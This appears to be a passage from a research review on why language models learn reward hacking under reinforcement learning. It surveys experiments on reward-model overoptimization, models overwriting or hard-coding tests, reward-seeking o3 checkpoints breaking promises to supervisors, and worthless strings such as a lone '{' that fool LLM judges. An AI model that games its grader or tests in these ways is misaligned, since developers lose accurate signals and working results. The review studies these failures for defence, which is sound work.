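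Several reasoning recipes, including DAPO, dropped the KL penalty, and training has also grown in scale. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than pre-training. One of his examples is Reflection AI's model Beam, whose pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much GPU time, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at its tasks. By comparison, the small model that learned to overwrite its tests in Wong and colleagues' experiment wrote only about 51,000 answers in 200 steps.

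Experiments that change one of the five factors at a time can show which matter. The first large set of such experiments used learned reward models.

### How far training can push against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization against a learned reward model increases. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used its scores as the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

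In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold reward. The curves that fit were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces the gain. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

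Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. The table shows these values for invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
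| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Gain in gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 403 |

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples per prompt. In this example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 samples, and losing all of it would take nearly 200 billion. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, it is hard to optimize far enough with best-of-n to lose the whole gain.

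The example also shows why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization. At a KL of 6.25, best-of-n has reached its peak and will only get worse, while reinforcement learning has gained 1.04, about 70% of what it will eventually gain, and is still improving. Best-of-n selects among answers the starting model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model, with each step building on the last. Without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike when compared by proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behavior a lot. So a reasoning run with a higher KL than an older run that used a different algorithm didn't necessarily optimize harder.

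Two of the five quantities, the weight of the KL penalty and the size of the policy, mattered less than one might expect. Changing the penalty's weight changed how far the model moved, but gold reward at any given distance stayed the same, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. In this setting, a more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more.

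The 2022 reinforcement learning runs all used a KL penalty of zero, except those that tested the penalty itself. Training against a reward model without the penalty therefore predates reasoning models, and in these runs average scores rose and then fell smoothly. This is some evidence against the idea that removing the penalty is enough to cause hard gaming, but it is limited, because a curve of average scores looks much the same whether the answers late in training are long and flattering or gibberish.

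The quality of the reward model also affects where the peak comes. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more preference data both helped, but they couldn't find a clean law for the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of at most K, the gain in gold reward is at most

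σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much the gold reward varies between answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula contains two ceilings, and the lower one applies. While K is small, moving further can bring more gain. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the data has no more information to offer, and moving further only risks over-optimization.

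Aouad and colleagues varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, which raises its logarithm from 6.4 to 12.6. If we ignore p and the constants, 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL distance. The gain grows with the square root of that distance, so it rises by a factor of about 1.4. A policy that moved a KL distance of 10 would be well past what 600 comparisons can support but within what 300,000 can.

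When a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, the predicted relation between M and the best achievable gain explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm without the square root fit about equally well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same samples. They did not train a policy, so the experiments concern selection among answers the starting model already gives. The derivation also assumes that gold rewards follow a bell curve.

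Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves show that more optimization eventually does harm, but the amount that does harm depends on how good the reward signal is. The same pressure is harmless against one reward model and excessive against another, so the optimization-strength explanation can't be about pressure alone, "whatever the signal".

### More of the same gaming, or a different kind?

A fall in gold reward could mean that the model is doing more of what it did before or that it has started doing something else. Gao and colleagues offer a simple statistical model in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both vary equally, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in gold reward. Under fairly mild assumptions, this kind of error slows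 progress but never reverses it. Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so if those assumptions held, training past the peak must have been selecting for something other than noise.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward, rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. They also measured how well an answer's length alone explained the change in its probability. Length explained more of the change in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and in models of every size it explained more when the KL budget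 was tight.

Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature that raises its score. As the budget loosened, length explained less, even though over-optimization was getting worse. Penalizing length directly did not stop the over-optimization. More optimization therefore changed the kind of gaming, from exploiting an obvious feature to exploiting less obvious ones. This gives some support to the optimization-strength explanation, and it suggests that the tight KL penalties of early RLHF may have been one reason why chatbots became so wordy. But these methods learn from a fixed set of answers, so the model never tries something new and gets rewarded for it, and they could hardly have shown a jump to hard gaming.

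An older experiment with a hand-written reward did show a jump. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a policy to drive a car joining a highway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, but the real aim was a short average commute. Small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slows the cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, since one car was stuck. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions.

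This is hard gaming of a program, and the loophole was there for the small networks too. The signal-type explanation predicts hard gaming under light optimization wherever a check has a loophole, and that didn't happen here. However, the networks differed in size, so the result is evidence about capability. It doesn't show what longer training would have done to a small network.

A language model can in principle make a similar jump to hard gaming well within the KL distances that researchers were already exploring in 2022. Wong and colleagues' model went from tampering with its tests in 0.09% of answers to passing only its own tests in 79%. That change implies a KL divergence of at least about 5.0, the value obtained by counting only whether an answer contains the hack. For comparison, best-of-n with 1,000 samples has a divergence of 5.9, and Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. If RLHF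 rarely produced hard gaming, KL distance can't explain why. It is more likely that the signal offered no such exploit, that training never sampled one, or that a penalty outweighed the reward for using it.

A jump in behavior also doesn't require a jump in pressure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation ties the change in how common a trait is to the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that appears in a share p of answers, the covariance is

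p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose that answers with an exploit earn 0.5 more on average. When one answer in a thousand contains the exploit, the covariance is about 0.0005. When half of them do, it is 0.125, or 250 times as large. The exploit therefore seems dormant for a long time and then spreads quickly, although the signal, the optimizer and the advantage of cheating stay the same. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact pace. If no answer contains the exploit, it can't spread. The same is true in the toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking*, where a trait that appears in none of the possible answers can't spread, however well it correlates with reward.

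In the same toy model, the reward depended only on the quality of an answer, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. Longer training can therefore amplify harmless side effects along with exploits. It does not amplify every flaw in the reward signal, however. In Zhang's experiment, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat over 400 steps.

### Early and late in one training run

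*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of OpenAI's frontier model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The study measured how *reward-seeking* each checkpoint was, meaning how far its behavior depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

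Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task at any cost. None of the documents describes how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

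The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty therefore made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high for the earlier checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one.

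Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the checkpoints' preference changed comparatively little.

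This is the best evidence so far that more reinforcement learning changes what a model responds to, and not only how well it performs. It supports one part of the optimization-strength explanation, because a model that works out what its grader checks, and acts on it, will exploit any flaw it knows about. But the later checkpoints were also more capable, so they may have been better at recalling the documents or seeing how they applied to the task. The comparisons without a grader only partly rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and European law would show no gap however well it remembered what users wanted and what the law required. Højmark and colleagues expect models that are more aware of their situation to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

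Reward-seeking is also not the same as gaming. In evaluations designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Those rates are high but nearly equal between the checkpoints, so training may have mainly increased sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. Gaming might also cause reward-seeking, rather than the reverse, if a model finds hard exploits early in a run. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

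The result may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that training against programs isn't enough to produce reward-seeking. If optimization strength is the explanation, Olmo's training may have been too light, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

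### Variety without more training

Lambert estimates that current training runs use about a million environments. The variety of environments is not one of the five quantities, and a developer can increase it without spending more on computing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

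Simple arithmetic shows why this might be so. Suppose a training run has 100,000 updates, split evenly across its environments. A habit that is rewarded in only one environment can be reinforced in 10,000 updates if there are ten environments, but in only ten updates if there are 10,000. A strategy of working out what the grader checks can be rewarded in all 100,000 updates either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches the same conclusion using a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety it needs to win out.

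The 26 kinds of exploit in EleutherAI's experiment spread far more slowly than Wong and colleagues' single loophole, so variety seems to have kept the models from learning any one of them. A general strategy of looking for loopholes would have earned reward throughout, but these models apparently didn't adopt it without prompting. If the reasoning above is right, variety should lead to general reward-seeking only in models that already reason about graders occasionally, probably the more capable ones.

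The prediction fits neither explanation well. If it is right, a developer could make hard gaming more common without changing the type of signal, adding updates or samples, or weakening the penalty. It also gives another reason the record is confounded, since training runs became both longer and more varied.

### Before and after reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared released models in eight settings they built, where a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grader checks only that every answer has the right format. Two settings use programming problems in which one of the tests is wrong, so a program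 can pass every test only by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models in these settings. In each pair, the second model was produced by giving the first reasoning training. The second model's rate of gaming was higher in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. They conclude that reasoning training substantially increases gaming.

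The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, though. In three of the pairs, training turned a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. DeepSeek's V3 became R1, Mistral Medium 3 became Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B became QwQ-32B. R1's training also included two rounds of fine-tuning on worked examples, according to Lambert's outline. In the fourth pair, from the Olmo 3 family, both models reason before they answer, but the second was also trained with direct preference optimization. This pair showed the smallest increase, 32%, so part of the larger increases may have come from learning to reason at all. The increase may also have been smaller because the earlier Olmo model was fine-tuned on answers written by R1 and QwQ-32B and may already have picked up their habits.

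Capability is another problem. Some of the models without reasoning training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings, such as the one with the empty file, to have a chance to cheat. A low rate of gaming in those cases is weak evidence of whether the model would cheat if it could.

Even perfectly isolating the effect of reasoning training wouldn't decide between the two explanations, because all four of the later models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, which changed the signal and increased the optimization at the same time. The much larger increase in coding could come from loopholes in the programs that graded their code, as the signal-type explanation holds, or from the amount of training on code. The 43% increase outside coding counts against a narrow version of the signal-type explanation, because it suggests that gaming can spread beyond the kind of task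 on which a flawed program graded the model. However, some of the models had also trained against reward models on a broader range of tasks, which could have contributed to that increase.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also changed how long a model could reason before it answered, which varies the amount of search but keeps the training and its reward signals the same. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. For the two Claude models, the gaming rate was highest, or tied for highest, with reasoning switched off. More search can lead a model to an exploit, but it also gives the model time to identify the exploit as something the user didn't want.

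## Why finding an exploit depends on both signal and search

Training exploits a flaw in the reward signal only if the policy samples an answer that the signal wrongly accepts and the updates then favor such answers over correct ones.

### The odds of a first discovery

If a policy produces some behavior with probability p each time it answers, the chance that the behavior appears at least once in M samples is

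1 − (1 − p)^M

Wong and colleagues' model tried to tamper with its tests in 0.09% of its answers before training. One training step of 256 answers therefore had a 21% chance of containing an attempt, and ten steps had a 90% chance. For rarer behaviors the size of the run matters much more:

| Propensity | One step (256 samples) | Short run (76,800 samples) | Very large run (100 million samples) |
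|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 54% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.8% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 billion | Almost none | 0.008% | 10% |

The last column is roughly the number of attempts that Lambert reports for Reflection AI's Beam. The table treats p as constant, though p changes once training begins. It still shows why a long run can produce behaviors that would almost never appear in a short one.

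To find an exploit, the search must sample the behavior and the signal must reward it. If the signal rewards the behavior a fraction f of the time, then p in the formula becomes p × f, the behavior's *exposure*. The starting model determines p, the signal determines f, and the amount of search determines M.

### A test with fourteen bad answers

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy learns first. They used 14 kinds of worthless answer that LLM judges sometimes mark as correct. These include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, the word "True", and a bare claim that the answer is correct. All would count as hard gaming, since they earn full reward without any attempt at the problem.

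The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the problems were math questions with integer answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference and supplied the only reward. Lyu and colleagues measured a judge's false-positive rate for each pattern by submitting the pattern's typical string as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it.

Lyu and colleagues controlled propensity by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the starting policy, so each string appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. They then sampled each version to measure its actual propensities, multiplied these by the false-positive rates, and recorded the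 results before any reinforcement learning.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine tested whether the result carried over to three held-out judges, and three were controls without seeded strings. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps of 256 answers with no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and were accepted by the judge had risen by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

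At least one pattern reached that level in 12 runs. In each of them, the first to reach it was the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in 6 of the 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity was first in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern to reach the level ranked highest on neither measure.

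The false-positive rate was much better at separating the patterns that a policy exploited at some point from those it never exploited. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 in the 24 core runs, against 0.974 for exposure and 0.847 for propensity. These scores don't show that the signal matters more than the policy, because Lyu and colleagues kept the doses within a 13-fold range, while the false-positive rates ran from zero to about 90%. In ordinary training, propensities can differ by far more than that.

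Of two judges, the one with higher general accuracy was exploited more often. This fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 13%. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one.

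Because the seeded strings had replaced a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with only two patterns each, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one of the two factors pointed to the wrong pattern. The table shows one run per pair. Each entry is the expected number of rewarded answers per step at the start of training, calculated as propensity × false-positive rate × 256.

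| Pair of patterns | Exploited first | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority; bare claim of correctness | 2.13% × 61% × 256 = 3.33 | 0.59% × 90% × 256 = 1.35 |
| "{"; "Thought process:" | 2.46% × 69% × 256 = 4.33 | 0.66% × 86% × 256 = 1.46 |
| Bare claim of correctness; fake system message | 1.40% × 90% × 256 = 3.23 | 1.87% × 30% × 256 = 1.43 |

The winner had the lower false-positive rate in the first two rows and the lower propensity in the third. Exposure predicted the winner in all six runs.

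In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern replaced the early winner before step 300. Wherever a second pattern emerged, including in the larger experiment, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Early in a run, the pattern that collects the most rewards becomes the most common. Once it fills most of each group of answers, it sets the average reward, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. A short run may therefore exploit whatever bad habit the policy already has, while a longer one moves on to the pattern the judge wrongly accepts most often, provided the policy still samples it.

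Lyu and colleagues also simulated patching a judge by having a rule reject one pattern throughout a run. When they blocked the pattern that had won before, another took its place, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. When they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the same pattern won as before. Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

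### How long the search takes

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. If x is the expected number of rewarded answers per step at the start, the onset step t in the main runs roughly followed

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

with natural logarithms. The slope is so close to −1 that this is nearly t = 281/x, so doubling the exposure halves the wait. For the first run in the table, the formula predicts onset at step 82, and it came at step 60. All six of the two-pattern runs were early by a similar margin, though inside the ranges that Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

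A simple explanation is that a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before exploitation begins, and exposure is the rate at which it receives them. In the main runs, the exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. When Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a box around it, exploitation began after about 300 accepted samples.

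The same arithmetic may explain why the three control runs, which had no seeding and stopped at 300 steps, showed no exploitation. The original policy produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. At 256 answers per step, that is at most 0.028 rewards per step, even if the judge accepts every such answer. Collecting 300 rewards at that rate would take about 10,800 steps, or 36 times the length of these runs. If the judge accepted 60% of them, it would take about 18,000 steps.

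In theory, more sampling would shorten this a lot. Ten times as many answers per step would cut the 10,800 steps to 1,080. With the 8,192 answers per round that *DAPO* samples, getting 300 rewards would take about 340 rounds.

These figures are a long extrapolation, because 0.028 is about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which any pattern won a run. They assume that propensity stays constant. In practice it would grow as rewards came in, which would shorten the wait, or the policy might drop the pattern. The 19 answers also combine 14 patterns, so each pattern is rarer than the total. Finally, 300 rewards may not have the same effect when they arrive in larger batches. GRPO averages over a batch, so an exploit that fills the same share of a larger batch doesn't have a stronger effect on any single update.

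Drawing more answers to the *same* prompt is different because it makes a rare exploit both more likely to turn up and, when every other answer fails, more strongly reinforced. By the formula in the first section, the only success gets an advantage of 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64.

Some evidence for this comes from coding tasks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two known loopholes: the replaceable test function from Wong and colleagues' environment, and a check that runs only the examples in the prompt. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks, and they found that raising the number of answers per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could make onset earlier.

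But in these runs, how often a policy hacked before training did not reliably predict when it would reach onset. A policy that hacked more often sometimes took longer than one that hacked less. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different times. Exposure seems to be a good way to rank the exploits available to one policy in one run, but it isn't enough to compare different policies and recipes. For those comparisons, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from the full record of a few small runs.

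A low propensity to exploit is also hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of exploits too rare to sample directly. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy write the opening of a chain of reasoning, and let the original model continue from there. It then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write that opening. Early in training, the estimates were still orders of magnitude too low.

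Earlier training can also greatly change a model's propensity to hack at the start of reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a stronger model wrote the fine-tuning examples, and 1.2% of them were hacks that nobody had asked for. A developer who keeps every example that passes the check would not notice them. That small share was enough to cause severe hacking once reinforcement learning began, even in otherwise weak models. If a policy repeats such a hack in 1.2% of its answers and the check always accepts it, about three hacks are rewarded in each step of 256 answers. With the same signal and optimizer, Lyu and colleagues' formula would then put onset near step 90 instead of beyond step 10,000.

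### Why hard problems matter

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set alone. It never exploited the judge on the easy set alone. Some patterns on easy problems had an exposure of up to 9.4 rewarded answers per step without becoming more common, while 1.92 was enough for a pattern to spread on hard problems.

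Part of the reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

The factor of 7/8 comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which makes these advantages a little smaller than those calculated earlier. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives an advantage of 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so each accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

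That alone would only slow exploitation down on easy problems. It stopped because the judge rejects some exploits, and those get a negative advantage. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is a big improvement on hard problems, where a typical answer succeeds 21% of the time. On easy problems, it does slightly worse than answering the question, so training discourages it. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison to their score, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns almost perfectly, at 0.993. The comparison also explains their one failed prediction in the patching experiment, where the judge accepted the favored pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers in general 26% of the time.

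The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But Wu and Tang, who used a program as the signal, also found that their models hacked less when honest solutions earned more reward. Evidence on the order of the problems supports the same conclusion. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began sooner with a curriculum that started with easy problems than with many others. They suggest that this is because the hard problems come last, when there are few correct answers to compete with a hack that the policy has already found. Orders that they chose with the help of their simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

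Task difficulty is a separate factor from the type of reward signal and the strength of optimization. It depends on how good the policy is at the task, and it can determine whether hard gaming appears even when the signal and the training recipe stay the same.

### How an exploit gains on correct answers

An accepted error and a correct answer earn the same reward. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so training that reached it would leave the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. Real training takes small steps that change the probabilities of many answers at once, so the ratio can drift and one answer can spread at the expense of the other.

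The growth condition from Moya and colleagues, which helped explain why Zhang's leaky tests did so little damage, adds up two parts of this drift. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* is the effect that honest successes have on the hacks: what the policy learns from them can spill over to the hacks or, if the leakage is negative, hold them back. *Hack bias* comes from the hacks' own rewards and grows with their share of the accepted answers. If the check accepts a share a of all answers, the log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

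a(1 − a) × (leakage + hack bias)

The drift is therefore slow when the check accepts almost nothing or almost everything.

Because of hack bias, the initial share of hacks can determine whether correctness improves. In a simulated choice problem, Moya and colleagues started with hacks as 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, it improved at first, then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

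They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a correct ending but a wrong beginning. They had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying may have displaced correct answers almost entirely because it passes the check on every prompt, whereas the model has to work out each correct answer separately.

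### Exploits that work on many prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much it matters whether an exploit works on every problem. Their task had 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 two-digit strings as possible answers, few enough that they could compute the probability of each one. The check accepted the correct product and one wrong string per problem. In one version every problem had its own wrong string, in another all 64 shared the same one, and others fell in between. All versions had the same false-positive rate.

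At the start, wrong strings made up about 12.8% of the accepted answers. Training cut this proportion to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong string. When all problems shared one, the proportion ended at 16.0% on average, but the runs varied too much to show a clear rise. With a learning rate three times as high, the proportion rose by 60 percentage points for the shared string and still fell for the separate ones. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar contrast.

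All the problems share one set of parameters, so the string becomes more likely on every problem when one accepts it, and less likely when one rejects it. To check this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, and the number of problems that shared the string then made no difference.

In their analysis, this effect favors a wrong answer when the share of the answer's probability that falls on prompts that accept it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The share is weighted by how strongly the prompts influence one another. Lyu and colleagues started from a different question but found something similar for difficulty. In both cases, an exploit has to succeed more often than the policy's typical answer. That threshold rises as the policy gets better at the task, so training can amplify an exploit early on and suppress it later.

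This controlled experiment supports the idea that reusability distinguishes a replaced test function, which spread rapidly in Wong and colleagues' runs, from the wrong programs that Zhang's tests accepted, each for a single exercise. Li and colleagues propose a similar reading of earlier studies but present it as a hypothesis. Their model has about 100,000 parameters, and they planted the wrong strings themselves. The result also reversed at the two highest learning rates, where training amplified even the strings that only one problem accepted.

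Something similar did happen in Deng and colleagues' larger models. When the check ran only the examples in the prompt, most of the wrong answers it accepted were honest attempts with bugs. Clear cases of hard-coding the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. Counting the accepted errors would not have predicted this, because copying the outputs from the examples is a method that can be used on every problem, while each bug is a mistake about one problem.

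How far a hack carries over to other problems also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized a tendency to hack from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The same tests and training could therefore lead to widespread hacking in one model family but only isolated hacks in another.

Some flaws are therefore much more worth fixing than others for a developer with limited time. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of wrong answers from the check. One patch removed the single shared string, and the other removed all the separate ones. Removing the shared string left the model 8 points more accurate than the other patch did at the learning rate their selection rule favored, and 38 points more accurate at the higher rate.

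### What is left of the choice between signal and search

If the number of rewarded exploits is roughly samples × propensity × false-positive rate, it makes little sense to attribute hard gaming to the signal or the search alone, because the factors multiply. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning in many domains, makes a related point in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The paper says that reward hacking is only partly a problem of badly specified rewards, as it is usually viewed, and that training dynamics also play a part.

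We can still ask whether changing only one factor would have been enough, but the answer depends on how often the starting policy tries the exploit, which neither explanation includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes off once it has been rewarded 300 times, and that an older setup would reward it an average of 0.01 times over a whole run. A newer setup draws 1,000 times as many samples, and its signal accepts the exploit 50 times as often, so the exploit is rewarded 500 times and takes off. More samples alone would have given 10 and the worse signal alone 0.5, so both changes were necessary. Now suppose the older setup would have rewarded the exploit 0.5 times, because its starting policy already tried the exploit more often. More samples alone would then give 500, so the change of signal wasn't needed.

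The *type* of signal affects this product only through the false-positive rate and how widely an exploit can be reused, and both vary greatly within a type. One of Lyu and colleagues' seven judges accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Another, the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings. Programs vary as much, since replacing the test function with a good substitute works every time unless the function is protected, in which case it never works. Programs could be more exploitable on average only if such reusable loopholes were more common in them, which none of these experiments measured.

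The best evidence for the product comes from LLM judges, one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and strings that researchers had planted in it. Deng and colleagues' runs extend parts of the account to programs and to models of up to 4 billion parameters, but in those runs a higher propensity didn't reliably mean an earlier onset. The account might fit a frontier model less well. A policy that finds exploits at random has a separate, small propensity for each one, but a policy that works out what its grader checks, as later checkpoints of o3 seemed increasingly inclined to do, could raise its propensity for many exploits at once, including some it had never sampled.

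## Sharp exploits of learned judges under reasoning-style training

When a model trains hard against a learned judge, the signal-type explanation predicts more soft gaming, while the optimization-strength explanation predicts sharp exploits. Since 2025, several groups have trained models this way using reasoning-training methods, usually GRPO with little or no KL penalty.

### Over a thousand steps against one judge

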